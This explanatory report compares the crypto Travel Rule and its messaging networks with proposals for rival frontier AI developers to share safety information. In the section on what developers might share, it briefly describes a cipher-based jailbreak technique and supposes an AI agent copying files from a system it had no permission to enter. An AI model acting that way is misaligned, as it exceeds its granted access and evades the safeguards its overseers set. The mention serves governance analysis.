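# The crypto Travel Rule as a precedent for sharing safety incidents between rival AI developers

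## What is the Travel Rule, and what are AI developers asked to share?

The Travel Rule is a requirement of anti-money-laundering law. A financial institution that sends money to another institution for a customer must also send data identifying the payer (the originator) and the recipient (the beneficiary). American banks have been subject to such a rule since 1996. In 2019 the international standard expanded to cover cryptocurrency exchanges, and companies competing for the same customers had to start giving each other those customers' names and account details.

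AI developers face a related problem, but no law yet makes them share information with each other. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, learns who is trying to misuse its model, which tricks defeat its safeguards and what has gone wrong. Its competitors could use that knowledge. Several of these companies have begun to share some of it voluntarily and on a small scale, and there are proposals to go further. Crypto exchanges have already gone from a written standard to working message networks between rivals. Their experience helps show how much AI developers could do by agreement and how much would need a law.

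### FATF and how its standards become law

The international rule comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris that the G7 countries founded in 1989. FATF writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has 38 member countries and territories, though it suspended Russia in February 2023. Nine regional bodies extend its standards to 205 jurisdictions, according to its July update on crypto-assets (FATF, 2026). The standards consist of numbered Recommendations, interpretive notes that explain what they require, and a glossary. The current set dates from February 2012 (FATF, 2012), and FATF last amended it in June 2026.

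FATF's Recommendations don't bind banks or exchanges directly. A legislature or regulator has to write each one into domestic law, and countries do so at different speeds. Seven years after FATF extended the Travel Rule to crypto-assets, 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered its survey question had passed a law.

FATF pressures countries by inspecting them. Assessors visit a country, as they visited the United States in March 2026, and grade its law against each Recommendation on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant. They also judge whether the law works in practice. In the current round of these "mutual evaluations", the country then receives a list of actions with deadlines, according to the summary of the June 2026 plenary by FATF (2026). FATF publicly lists countries with serious gaps. It monitors those on the "grey list" more closely, and calls on other countries to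 apply stricter checks or countermeasures to those on the "black list".

After the October 2026 plenary, 18 countries were on the grey list and three (North Korea, Iran and Myanmar) were on the black list, according to *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 品傳媒. Vietnam is on the grey list and under growing pressure. It missed deadlines for ten items in its action plan in May 2025, and FATF has told it to show concrete progress by February 2027 or face a further step. The plenary also ordered a special review of countries with significant crypto activity, which FATF has not yet named. The first results are due in June 2027.

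### From wire transfers to crypto-assets

FATF wrote the original Travel Rule, Recommendation 16, for wire transfers between banks. The rule is meant to give investigators ready access to basic facts about who paid whom, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025).

FATF applied the Travel Rule to crypto-assets through a separate recommendation, Recommendation 15, which deals with new technologies. In October 2018 it revised that Recommendation and added "virtual asset" and "virtual asset service provider" (VASP) to its glossary. A VASP is a business that trades, moves or holds crypto-assets for customers. Most of the large ones are exchanges, so this section uses "exchange" as shorthand. In June 2019 FATF added an interpretive note to Recommendation 15 that applied the rest of its standards to these businesses, including the duties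 in Recommendation 16. An exchange's Travel Rule duty therefore arises under Recommendation 15, which takes the content of that duty from Recommendation 16. This structure determines what the latest revision means for crypto.

FATF says institutions must "obtain, hold, and transmit specific originator and beneficiary information immediately and securely". "Immediately" means no later than the transfer itself, so an exchange that sends the coins today and a batch of names at the end of the week has not complied.

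For a crypto transfer the standard list is short:

- the originator's name
- the originator's account number or wallet address
- one further identifier for the originator: a physical address, a national identity number, a customer number, or date and place of birth
- the beneficiary's name
- the beneficiary's account number or wallet address

The sending exchange has to verify its own customer's information. It cannot verify the beneficiary, who is not its customer, so the receiving exchange checks the beneficiary's name in the message against its own records.

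FATF allows countries to set a threshold of 1,000 US dollars or euros. Below it, an exchange must still send the names and wallet addresses but need not verify them unless it suspects something. The United States requires the data for transfers of $3,000 or more. Mayer Brown gives that figure for funds transfers in general, and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, applies the same rule to crypto-assets. The European Union's Regulation 2023/1113, which has applied since the end of 2024, sets no minimum for transfers between crypto businesses, so the data must accompany every such transfer. An exchange with customers in both the United States and the European Union must therefore follow two different rules about when to send the data.

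FATF rewrote Recommendation 16 in June 2025. The new text covers all "payments or value transfers" and, for cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros, standardises the data as name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). According to Mayer Brown, it also requires the beneficiary's country and town, and an official identifier for companies that have one, but no longer requires the originator's national identity number. Receiving institutions must also take steps against misdirected payments, for example by checking that the name and account number match. The changes take effect by the end of 2030, and FATF (2026) released draft guidance on them for consultation in June 2026.

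The revised rule has little immediate effect on exchanges. According to Mayer Brown, FATF says in its introduction to the new text that the rule does not apply to VASPs directly and will reach them through Recommendation 15, the separate framework for new technologies. Until then, the list above still applies to crypto.

### Why a blockchain transfer does not carry the data

A bank transfer is a message from the sending bank to the receiving bank. The message has fields for names and addresses, so the identifying data is sent with the payment order.

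A Bitcoin transaction has no such fields. It records which coins are moving, how much goes to which addresses, and a digital signature proving that the sender controls the coins. An address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key. Anyone can generate one without giving a name, and nothing in it shows whether an exchange or a private person holds the key. Some transactions can carry a little text, but the ledger is public and permanent, so an exchange that wrote a customer's home address there would expose it to everyone.

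Suppose a customer of an exchange in Seoul sends $5,000 in bitcoin to a friend who has an account at an exchange in Singapore. The Seoul exchange sees only the address its customer typed in. It has to work out that the address belongs to the Singapore exchange, check that the company is fit to receive personal data, and send the sender's and recipient's names separately while the coins move on the blockchain. The industry built the Travel Rule networks to carry this information. If the friend keeps the coins in his own wallet, there is no institution to receive the names.

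### What frontier developers might tell one another

On the AI side there is no single message with five fields. Proposals for sharing cover at least three different things.

A misuse report is a notice that an account or a group has tried to use a model for harm. For example, it might describe a group that opened forty accounts to get help writing ransomware. Some developers already publish reports of such cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's assessment of AI companies, lists two by Anthropic, from March and August 2025. It describes the company's misuse reports as covering real attempts to exploit its model Claude, how the company detected them and what it did in response. But public reports usually leave out the email addresses or payment details that another company could use to recognise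 the same people.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak signature is a pattern that developers can use to recognise a jailbreak, similar to a virus signature in antivirus software. For example, a jailbreak signature could be the wording of a prompt that puts a forbidden request into a cipher and tells the model to answer in the same cipher.

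A safety incident is a failure of an AI model, or of the controls around it, that caused harm or could have. For example, an AI agent might copy files from a system it had no permission to enter.

Misuse reports are the most similar to Travel Rule data because they can also identify particular people, which raises privacy law issues. Jailbreak signatures are technical information that attackers could also use to carry out the jailbreak. Incident reports mostly pose a problem for the company that writes them, which may fear a lawsuit or regulatory action.

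The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-funded non-profit through which Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. Its short May 2026 paper, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, argues that people use these three terms interchangeably and design bad rules as a result. The paper distinguishes them as follows.

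| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After a defined event, within a set time | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, normally from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the harm and repairing it |
| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and other oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

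Sharing is usually voluntary and depends on trust, while reporting is usually a legal duty with a threshold that determines which events count. The Frontier Model Forum wants near misses and early warning signs to be shared voluntarily. It warns against making participation in a sharing forum trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This argument is plausible, but the Forum's funders would have to file the reports, so its preference for narrow reporting duties is unsurprising.

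The Travel Rule does not fit any column of that table, because the FMF's scheme has no category for a legal duty to inform a competitor. As with incident reporting, the law requires a company to send data when a defined event occurs, but the data go to a competitor, as with information sharing.

### Why compare the two

People in AI governance tend to look to sources other than the Travel Rule for models of information exchange. The Frontier Model Forum cites aviation, nuclear energy and cybersecurity. Some proposals do borrow from finance. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes extending banks' duty to identify their customers to companies that rent out computing power on the scale that frontier models need. PulseAugur's *AI leaders call for external governance, citing financial sector model*, a brief news summary, mentions a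 proposal to govern AI through shared norms and assessments, as FATF does for finance. That proposal draws on FATF as an institution. The narrower comparison, between the Travel Rule and the exchange of safety information among AI developers, appears to be original to this report.

The comparison rests first on the companies' similar positions. Coinbase, Gemini and Kraken sell similar services to similar customers, yet their engineers worked with colleagues from BitGo and Fidelity to build an early Travel Rule tool. CoinDesk reported that one hurdle was how to pass customers' personal data between firms. Frontier AI developers are also rivals, and in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) thinks the commercial pressure on them could set off a race to the bottom on safety. Felstead sees information sharing as one remedy but adds that fear of antitrust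 law may deter companies from it. The information they would share is similarly confidential because it concerns their users or the weaknesses of their products.

A money launderer turned away by one exchange can also try another, and will do best at the one that knows least about them. The evidence for this in crypto mostly concerns countries rather than individual exchanges. FATF (2026) said in announcing its July update that many countries have yet to put their crypto rules into practice, and that organised crime groups take advantage of this to move billions. FATF (2026) said in its report on its February plenary that criminals exploit gaps and differences in the supervision of offshore exchanges. The same pattern is plausible for AI, but it is an inference. A user banned by one developer can open an account with another, and a jailbreak that works on one model is worth trying on others.

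The comparison is weakest on what triggers the duty to share. Under the Travel Rule, a transfer between two crypto exchanges determines when to send the data, to whom, and about which two people. AI developers have no such transaction between them, so when one bans an account, it can't tell from the ban alone which competitor needs to know, or whether any does.

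## How does a Travel Rule message reach the other exchange?

Suppose Mina, a customer of exchange A, wants to send 2 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to Jonas, a customer of exchange B. Jonas has given her the deposit address that B assigned to him. Exchanges and software companies have built several competing networks to get the two customers' details from A to B. These networks use largely the same data format, but they differ in how they find the receiving exchange, how that exchange proves its identity, and how much a central operator can see.

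### What exchange A writes in the message

Most of the networks use a common format called IVMS101, the interVASP Messaging Standard. It works like a shared form. It fixes which boxes exist and what belongs in them, but leaves open how one exchange sends the form to another. For Mina's transfer, the form might look like this:

| Part of the form | What exchange A fills in |
|---|---|
| Originator | Surname: Keller. Given name: Mina. Home address in Zurich, with the country code CH. Date and place of birth. Her account number or wallet address at A |
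| Originator's exchange | A's registered name, address and company identifier |
| Beneficiary | Surname: Berg. Given name: Jonas. His Ethereum address at B |
| Beneficiary's exchange | B's registered name |

The IVMS101 form describes people and companies, so A puts the amount (2 ETH), the blockchain and the destination address in a separate block of transaction details and sends the two together.

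The law and the network determine which boxes A must fill. The EU regulation, as quoted in Coinbase's *EBA Consultation on the Travel Rule Guidelines* (2024), requires either Mina's address, official document number and customer number, or her date and place of birth. The Korean network CODE always requires the originator's date of birth but lets A omit the beneficiary's.

The format also covers small details that matter when two databases have to match. According to TRISA's *FAQ*, IVMS101 helps with text encodings, identity number systems, phonetic versions of names and standard country codes. B will compare "Jonas Berg" with its own records, and the comparison can fail if A has entered the name in the wrong order. CODE has a specific error code for this, and its guide, CodeVASP's *Communication Scenarios*, suggests that A retry with the first and last names swapped.

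### Finding the exchange behind the address

A sees only the address that Mina pasted into the withdrawal screen, not which company controls it. *Travel Rule Research*, published by Circle, the company that issues the dollar-backed token USDC, lists several solutions. Exchanges could maintain a registry that links addresses to companies, ask one another before each transfer, or buy software that infers who controls an address from patterns on the public ledger. They could also introduce a new kind of address that contains the recipient's identity. The paper objects to some of these options because they would create "dangerously omniscient data barons", middlemen who know which company holds every address.

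In CODE, A shows Mina a list of exchanges on the network and she picks B. A then asks B whether the address is one of its own, and sends no names until B confirms. This check keeps A from sending Mina's date of birth to a company that has nothing to do with the payment if she picks the wrong exchange. In that case, A can ask CODE to search the rest of the network for the address.

### TRISA, step by step

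TRISA, the Travel Rule Information Sharing Architecture, is an open-source protocol supported by a Delaware non-profit. Exchanges that use it send messages directly to each other. The non-profit mainly provides a directory and vouches for each member's identity.

TRISA relies on pairs of cryptographic keys. Exchange B publishes its public key and keeps its private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, but only B's private key can decrypt it. B can also use its private key to make a digital signature, a code computed from the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the message.

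This is only useful if A knows that the public key belongs to B. A certificate is a digital document that ties a key to a named company, and a certificate authority issues and signs certificates. TRISA is the authority for its own network and gives certificates only to companies it has vetted. It can revoke a certificate if, for example, the key has leaked or the company has closed.

The documentation from TRISA, together with the details in TRISA's *Certificate Authority*, gives the following sequence for a transfer like Mina's:

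1. A looks up B in TRISA's Global Directory Service and retrieves the network address of B's server and its public key.
2. A connects to the server and presents its certificate. B checks that TRISA's authority signed it and that A is in the directory. B then presents its own certificate, and A makes the same checks.
3. A places the IVMS101 form and the transaction details in a "secure envelope", which it encrypts, signs and labels with the time and a unique number.
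4. B opens the envelope and checks the details about Jonas against its own records, correcting them if necessary. It adds the time of receipt, signs and encrypts the contents again, and returns them under the same number.
5. A checks the reply and publishes the 2 ETH transaction on the blockchain.
6. A adds the transaction ID, which anyone can use to find the payment on the blockchain, and sends the envelope to B again. B adds a new time of receipt, signs it and sends it back.
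7. Both exchanges store the result for as long as the law requires.

The two-way check in step 2 is called mutual TLS. Ordinary TLS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a bank's website, and only the website has to prove its identity. Mutual TLS encrypts traffic in the same way but requires both sides to prove their identity.

The secure envelope adds another layer of encryption. According to TRISA's *Glossary*, public-key encryption is slow for large amounts of data, so systems usually encrypt the data with an ordinary secret key and use the public key only to pass on that secret key. TRISA's envelope works this way. Its contents stay encrypted after the connection closes, so each exchange can store the sealed envelope in any database, and a thief who copied the database would still need the private key to read them.

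The countersigned receipt gives both companies the same evidence. If an investigator asks about the payment three years later, A can show what it sent and that B acknowledged it, so B can't plausibly claim it received a different name.

If B can't answer at once, perhaps because an employee has to review the case, it can send a "pending" reply that states the earliest and latest times A should expect an answer, and A should wait until then. B can also reject the transfer with an error, for instance because the address isn't its own.

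That last error points to a weakness in TRISA's directory, which shows how to reach B but not which Ethereum addresses B holds. A has to identify the right exchange by relying on Mina, using ledger-analysis software, or asking one exchange after another. TRISA has a function for confirming an address, but its published sequence omits this step and has A send the envelope with the customer data right after connecting. If A picks the wrong exchange and skips the confirmation, Mina's details go to an exchange that has been vetted but has no part in the transfer.

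Another difficulty is that some exchanges combine 50 to 200 customer payments into a single blockchain transaction to save on fees, and would like to send the customer data in one batch at the end of the day. According to TRISA, the US Treasury's FinCEN accepts this, provided that the receiving exchange withholds the coins from its customer until it has received the data and completed its screening. Jonas could then wait many hours for a payment that the blockchain settled in minutes. Sending the data at the end of the day also fits badly with FATF's requirement that it be sent no later than the transfer.

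### TRUST and its bulletin board

The large American exchanges took a different approach. In October 2020, twenty-five US firms published a design that uses a central "bulletin board" to find the recipient and then sends the data directly, according to The Block's *Working group of U.S. crypto firms unveil their data-sharing solution* (2020). The resulting network launched in February 2022 as TRUST, the Travel Rule Universal Solution Technology. Coinbase operates it, although a compliance officer at one founding member told The Block that all members have an equal say (*Coalition of US crypto firms unveils travel rule compliance platform, TRUST*).

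On TRUST, exchange A queries the bulletin board with Jonas's Ethereum address. If B is a member and has claimed the address, A learns where to send the Travel Rule data, as 21 Analytics, a Swiss company that sells Travel Rule software, explains in *TRUST Flow*. A then sends the form directly to B over an encrypted connection, so the customer data does not pass through the bulletin board.

B must first prove that it controls the address. Fireblocks' *Interact with TRUST*, a guide for exchanges that use Fireblocks to store their coins, shows how:

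1. B asks TRUST for a unique code.
2. B combines the Ethereum address and the code into a short message.
3. B signs the message with the private key that controls the address.
4. TRUST checks the signature and answers "VALID".

Only someone who can spend the coins at an address can produce this signature, so B cannot claim an address that belongs to another exchange. The code ties the signature to one request, which should stop anyone from reusing an old signature. However, for Ethereum, Fireblocks can prove control of only the default address of each customer vault, so B would have to make sure that Jonas's deposit address is the default one.

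TRUST also uses mutual TLS, but it doesn't run its own certificate authority. 21 Analytics' *Obtaining Certificates for TRUST* recommends certificates under X9, a framework designed for the financial industry. As of March 2026, TRUST also accepted certificates from commercial authorities such as GlobalSign and GoDaddy. The certificate therefore identifies the company at the other end of the connection, and TRUST decides separately whether that company may join.

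To join TRUST, an exchange must pass an independent review of its money-laundering controls, security and privacy. Existing members then vote on whether to admit it. In *TRUST*, Notabene, which sells a competing service, warns of potential conflicts of interest. Notabene has a commercial reason to object, but the concern is fair because members compete with the applicants they vote on. A rejected applicant loses the main route for exchanging Travel Rule data with Coinbase.

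Members share the running costs equally. Notabene estimates $50,000 or less per exchange for the first year, plus a fee for the review. Smaller companies can join for free.

Whether TRUST stores customer data centrally depends on what counts as customer data. Coinbase's *TRUST*, the network's own page, says that it "never centrally stores sensitive customer information". Names, birth dates and home addresses go directly from A to B, and no published description of the network contradicts this. But according to Notabene, the server that Coinbase hosts holds hashed blockchain addresses. A hash is a fixed-length code that a computer can easily calculate from an input but cannot easily reverse. Hashing protects these addresses less than it would a password, because every used Ethereum address is public. Someone with access to the server could hash all of them and look for matches, unless the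 system adds a secret value. They would not learn who Jonas is, but they might learn that B holds his address, which exchanges may not want a competitor to know. Notabene adds that TRUST's software is closed and that outsiders can't find security audits of the server.

### An open protocol with nothing in the middle

Some exchanges wanted no central operator. In November 2019, *OpenVASP*, by David Riegelnig of the Swiss firm Bitcoin Suisse, proposed an open protocol. A separate working group developed the Travel Rule Protocol (TRP) and merged with the OpenVASP Association in late 2021. TRP is now the association's protocol. It is free, and exchanges can install it without applying to anyone.

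With TRP, Jonas sends Mina a "Travel Address" that B has created for him, instead of an Ethereum address. It is a web address encoded as a random-looking string that starts with "ta". The example in 21 Analytics' *How the TRP Travel Address Solves the FATF Travel Rule* decodes to a page at "beneficiary.com". When Mina pastes the Travel Address into her withdrawal screen, A decodes it to find which server to contact.

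A sends the customer data to that server. B then approves or rejects the transfer. If B approves, it returns the Ethereum address where A should send the 2 ETH. A publishes the transaction and notifies B. Mina never handles the Ethereum address, so she can't mistype it.

This simplicity also causes TRP's drawbacks. TRP has no directory and does not name a certificate authority, according to TRISA's *OpenVASP/TRP Integration*. A can see that it has reached "beneficiary.com", but has to find out for itself who runs that website and whether the company is fit to receive Mina's data. TRP also encrypts only the connection, so the message is readable once it reaches B's server, and B must arrange its own protection for storing it.

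The Travel Address has been a greater obstacle. Every exchange has to add it to both its deposit and withdrawal screens, and A gains little from doing so until B does the same. Notabene's *What is TRP?* reports that TRP has had limited success even in Switzerland, and that most early members have left the association or are not actively building TRP into their systems. Notabene isn't neutral, because it publishes an alternative protocol. 21 Analytics, whose *Travel Rule Protocol* describes TRP as the leading decentralised protocol, isn't neutral either, because it contributes to TRP. But Notabene's account of the difficulty is believable, because a new address format needs all sides to change at once.

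### Korean networks and commercial hubs

South Korea began enforcing its Travel Rule in March 2022 for transfers above one million won, then about $830. By then its exchanges had built two networks. Dunamu, which operates the country's largest exchange, Upbit, founded VerifyVASP. Upbit's competitors Bithumb, Coinone and Korbit founded CODE. The crypto news site Forkast reported that the networks signed an agreement to connect just before the rule took full effect. They did not complete the link until a month later, according to its article *Cryptocurrency investors in South Korea catch a break on ‘Travel Rule’*.

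Every message between the exchanges passes through CODE. A fetches B's public key from CODE, encrypts the form with it and sends the result to CODE's server, which forwards it to B. CODE checks A's signature on the message but cannot read the contents, because it doesn't have B's private key. Its current design follows what CodeVASP calls a "zero-storage principle", under which its servers keep no personal data. This seems to be a change of plan, since Forkast described a system before the launch that would use a blockchain to record transactions and customer data on members' computers.

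Each member exchange runs VerifyVASP software, called an enclave server, on its own premises. The enclave encrypts and decrypts the customer data, while a central VerifyVASP server directs messages to the right member. In a press release carried by AAP, VerifyVASP called its protocol "fully decentralised" and peer-to-peer, while The Grid, a directory of crypto companies, lists it as using "a centralized relay". Both descriptions have some basis, because the central server does not store personal data but members rely on it to route their messages.

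Notabene is a commercial hub. An exchange connects to it once, and Notabene handles messages over several protocols, along with compliance rules and record-keeping. Who can read Mina's data depends on how A sets up the connection. Documentation from Ripple, a payments company whose custody software works with Notabene, describes two options. A can submit the IVMS101 form in readable text and let Notabene encrypt it. Notabene's systems then handle the unencrypted data, at least briefly. Or A can encrypt the form with B's public key first, so that Notabene forwards the contents without being able to read them. The first option takes less work but requires A to trust Notabene as well as B.

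### When the coins move

A blockchain transfer is practically irreversible, so it matters whether B can object before A sends the 2 ETH. CODE's standard procedure gives B that chance:

1. B decrypts the form and compares it with its records.
2. B replies that it approves the transfer, or denies it and gives a reason.
3. If B has approved, A publishes the transaction, and B watches the blockchain for the coins.
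4. A sends B the transaction ID. B attaches it to the stored form and adds 2 ETH to Jonas's balance.

Some exchanges refuse to credit a deposit until they have the transaction ID. If the ID doesn't arrive, the receiving exchange can ask the sending exchange for the status of the transfer. CODE also supports notification after the transfer, for exchanges in countries that permit it.

TRISA follows the same order, and B replies before the payment. TRUST appears to be looser. According to 21 Analytics, A can make the blockchain transaction once it has sent the data. B reviews the data before crediting Jonas, but it may already have the coins by then.

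Returning the coins can be hard. VerifyVASP's *Consultation Paper Response*, written for the European Banking Authority as it drafted guidelines on the EU rule, points out that most exchanges pay all their customers' withdrawals from shared wallets, so the sending address on the blockchain isn't Mina's. If B returned the 2 ETH to that address, A might not know whose coins they were, or a custodian that A no longer uses might receive them. B would have to obtain a separate return address, and the return is itself a transfer that may need its own Travel Rule message. VerifyVASP has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a system that checks details before a transfer, but its description of the mechanics is accurate.

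The same response shows why laws should define "the transfer" carefully. The EU draft would have allowed the data to arrive "before the transfer is completed". VerifyVASP identified four moments that could count as completion, from the start of the blockchain transaction to the point where Jonas can use the coins. These can be a few seconds to a few days apart. VerifyVASP asked the authority to require the data before or at the start instead.

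### How the networks compare

| Network | Who admits members | Who can read the customer data | What sits in the middle | Link to exchanges outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRISA | TRISA, after vetting | The two exchanges | A directory and a certificate authority | A partial bridge to TRP |
| TRUST | Existing members, by vote after an outside review | The two exchanges | A bulletin board on Coinbase's servers | TRUSThub, a platform open to non-members |
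| TRP | No one; any exchange can use it | The two exchanges | Nothing | The bridge to TRISA, or software that handles several protocols |
| Notabene | Notabene | The two exchanges, and Notabene if the sender submits readable data | Notabene's servers | Connections to several protocols |
| VerifyVASP | VerifyVASP, after checking licences and owners | The two exchanges | A server that routes encrypted messages | The 2022 link to CODE |
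| CODE | CODE, after a review | The two exchanges | A server that relays encrypted messages | Links to VerifyVASP and to the commercial hub Sumsub |

TRUST is the largest of the networks that publish membership figures. Coinbase counted over 90 members in 18 countries in February 2024. 21 Analytics' *TRUST* (2025, updated March 2026) gave over 195, and its later guide, *The Travel Rule Universal Solution Technology Explained*, gives more than 200 in 38 countries. Members now include PayPal, Revolut and the bank BNY as well as crypto exchanges. But in early 2025, Notabene understood that many members had not yet started using TRUST, because connecting it to their own systems was so complex.

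The Grid lists VerifyVASP as active. According to a profile on the partner site Web3Connect, it has more than 150 members in over 30 jurisdictions and has processed over $400 billion in transactions. CODE's documentation describes a working network that is open to new members but gives no member count. Adding the networks' member counts together would count some exchanges twice, since Bybit and Crypto.com, for example, appear as members of both TRUST and VerifyVASP.

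Outsiders can't easily tell how many exchanges use TRISA, because it shows its full member list only to members. An undated page by Notabene, *TRISA*, claims that most development took place in 2020 and then stalled, but it also mentions frequent and recent activity on TRISA's code. TRISA's own documentation shows work continuing well after 2020. TRP has no members to count. Software companies still support it, but that reveals little about how many transfers it handles.

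### When the two exchanges use different networks

Suppose that A belongs only to TRUST and B only to CODE. Both can write a correct IVMS101 form, but a common format solves only the easiest part of the problem, and A still can't deliver the form to B. B hasn't claimed Jonas's address on TRUST's bulletin board, so A can't find B there. A also lacks B's public key and a certificate that CODE would recognise.

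If A sends the 2 ETH anyway, B receives coins with no message. Under CODE's procedure for such an "anonymous transaction", B finds out that the deposit address belongs to Jonas but does not yet credit him. B gives CODE the transaction ID, and CODE asks its members whether one of them sent the payment. If a member recognises it, B requests the missing data from that exchange. A isn't a member, so B has to ask Jonas where the money came from unless CODE finds A through a link to another network.

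Bridges between networks would avoid this, but Coinbase argued against requiring them in its 2024 letter to the European Banking Authority. It wrote that connected networks must cater to whichever has the lowest security and privacy standards. If one network keeps customer data in a central database, or admits exchanges without proper checks, every network connected to it shares the risk. Coinbase proposed that regulators look for a network with broad coverage instead, and predicted that TRUST would become as universal as SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. As the operator of the largest network, Coinbase has an obvious interest in that outcome.

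The bridge between TRISA and TRP can weaken security. It can carry a plain TRP message, a message in an encrypted but unsealed envelope, or a full TRISA envelope. A TRISA member that accepts plain messages loses the sealed record and, unless it also requires signatures, the proof of what each side sent. But TRISA lets each member refuse plain messages, or refuse any partner without a TRISA certificate. Two networks can therefore connect without forcing every member to accept the weaker standard, although strict members will reach fewer exchanges.

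VerifyVASP objected on technical grounds to a requirement in the authority's draft that systems convert information from one format to another. A message that A has encrypted for B is unreadable to everyone in between, so a middleman would have to decrypt it before converting it. VerifyVASP concluded that the exchanges should do any conversion on their own systems, where they already hold the data legitimately.

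The company 21 Analytics sells software that an exchange installs on its own computers and can use to send messages over several protocols. In May 2026 the company announced that it was the first plug-and-play provider to connect to TRUST, and called this a major step towards interoperability (21 Analytics, 2026). TRUST has thus moved some way towards interoperability, which its operator had warned against two years earlier. With this connection, A doesn't have to write its own software, but it still has to pass TRUST's review to become a member.

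Many exchanges join several networks, so the same exchange can appear two or three times in the list that Mina sees. CODE advises members to remove these duplicates by matching company identifiers. It also warns them that two exchanges with a working connection may still not accept each other's transfers. Each may want to examine the other before it sends any customer data. VerifyVASP told the European Banking Authority that, in its experience, these examinations delayed new connections more than incompatible software did.

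## How do exchanges check the recipient and protect the data?

Before exchange A sends Mina's date of birth to exchange B, it has to find out which company controls Jonas's wallet address, whether that company really is B, and whether it can trust B with personal data. The last check matters because even a correctly identified B might leave Mina's details on an unprotected server or be owned by criminals. Compliance staff call A's checks on B "counterparty due diligence".

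### What FATF asks of the sender

FATF's *Updated Guidance VA VASP* (October 2021) contains the most detailed instructions. It divides the checks into three phases and presents them as advice, not as fixed steps. FATF warns on its website that the document does not reflect later changes to its standards.

Exchange A first determines whether Jonas's address belongs to an exchange or a private wallet. FATF said it knew of no technique that could identify the exchange from the address alone "exhaustively, precisely, and accurately in all circumstances".

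Once A has a name, from Mina or from a lookup, it has to match that name to a legal entity. One crypto brand can cover several companies in different countries, and perhaps only some of them hold a licence. FATF asks governments to maintain lists of regulated companies with at least each company's name and registered address, preferably in a format that software can read. But a bank that handles crypto under its banking licence may not appear on its country's list of crypto companies, and exchanges that don't know this might refuse to deal with it.

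A then assesses whether B is fit to receive customer data. It should examine B's controls against money laundering, so that it doesn't send the data to criminals or sanctioned companies, and consider whether B can protect sensitive information. FATF wants A to confirm that B's anti-money-laundering controls are independently audited, although B's internal auditors may do the audit.

A has to finish these checks before it first sends data to B. It doesn't have to repeat them for every transfer, but it should renew them periodically. It should also check B again if it sees a warning sign, such as a suspicious pattern of transactions, bad press or a penalty from a regulator.

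If A reasonably believes that B won't handle the data securely, FATF allows A to withhold the data and still send the coins, provided that A considers the money-laundering risk acceptable. A then needs an alternative procedure that its supervisor can review. This exception protects Mina's privacy but partly undermines the rule's purpose, because B receives the coins without her name and can't screen her against sanctions lists. A still has to collect and keep the data, so an investigator could get it from A.

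FATF lets each exchange decide whom to deal with, and accepts that an exchange will consider how profitable the relationship would be as well as how risky. This gives A an incentive to accept the counterparties its customers use most, even when they are risky, because refusing them would lose it the most business.

### What a certificate proves

An identity certificate helps with only part of this. An exchange can request one from TRISA by stating its internet domain, organisation name, city and country. It needs a new certificate to change any of these details.

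If the two-way check between A and B succeeds, A knows that the server it reached holds the private key of the company that TRISA registered as B. The certificate doesn't show that B controls Jonas's address, still has a valid licence, or stores data safely. TRISA's guide to the certificate authority doesn't mention this gap, and says that two exchanges whose certificates match are satisfied that "they can trust each other with private customer data". The certificate alone can't justify that trust, which depends on TRISA's vetting before it issued the certificate, and the results of that vetting go out of date.

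The proof also depends on who has held the private key. TRISA can have the key created for an exchange, which then downloads it in a password-protected file. The exchange can instead create the key on its own hardware and send TRISA only a signing request. TRISA says this second method is often preferable because the private key does not have to be sent over the network.

When TRISA revokes a certificate, it can record a reason from a standard list. The list includes a compromised key, a closed company, a change of affiliation, the withdrawal of a privilege and a temporary hold, and the default is "unspecified". The reason affects what B's partners have to do. If B has closed, A only has to stop sending, but if someone has stolen B's key, A may already have sent customer data to an impostor and has to review its past messages. Revocation helps only after someone has told TRISA about the problem,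 and only if A checks the certificate's status before it sends.

B also has reason to check A. If B told anyone who asked whether an address was its own, a stranger could ask about each address on the public ledger and compile a list of those B controls. In Circle's research design, A posts a public request containing its own identity and a hash of Jonas's address. B either answers immediately ("fast mode") or first looks A up in a registry of regulated institutions ("suspicious mode"). Circle wanted there to be several open registries, so that no single organisation would decide who counts as a legitimate exchange. But it left the authentication step out of its prototype and postponed research on it.

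### Questionnaires, licences and repeat checks

Standard questionnaires save exchanges from writing new questions for each partner. On TRISA's questionnaire, called TRIXO, an exchange states which authority regulates it, whether it verifies its customers' identities, which Travel Rule threshold applies to it, and whether it is required to protect personal data and does so. Banks have long used a similar form from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, and FATF suggests that form as a starting point for crypto.

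B fills in the questionnaire itself, and a dishonest exchange would give the same answers as an honest one, so FATF says A should verify what B tells it. A can look up B and its owners in company registers, and look for B on regulators' lists. For evidence of risk, FATF suggests checking court and enforcement databases, B's annual reports to a stock exchange, reputable newspapers, and published assessments of B's home country.

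A licence is useful evidence because an authority with legal powers has examined B, or should have. Its value depends on the country. FATF expects that an exchange can assume a regulated company in its own country faces the same supervision as it does. The exchange can't assume this about a company abroad, and FATF suggests governments may treat all exchanges from a country without effective licensing as high-risk.

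The EU has made some of these checks compulsory. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023), also known as the Transfer of Funds Regulation, an exchange that enters into a continuing relationship with a crypto company outside the Union has to:

- determine whether the company has a licence or registration
- learn about its business, its reputation and the quality of its supervision
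- assess its controls against money laundering
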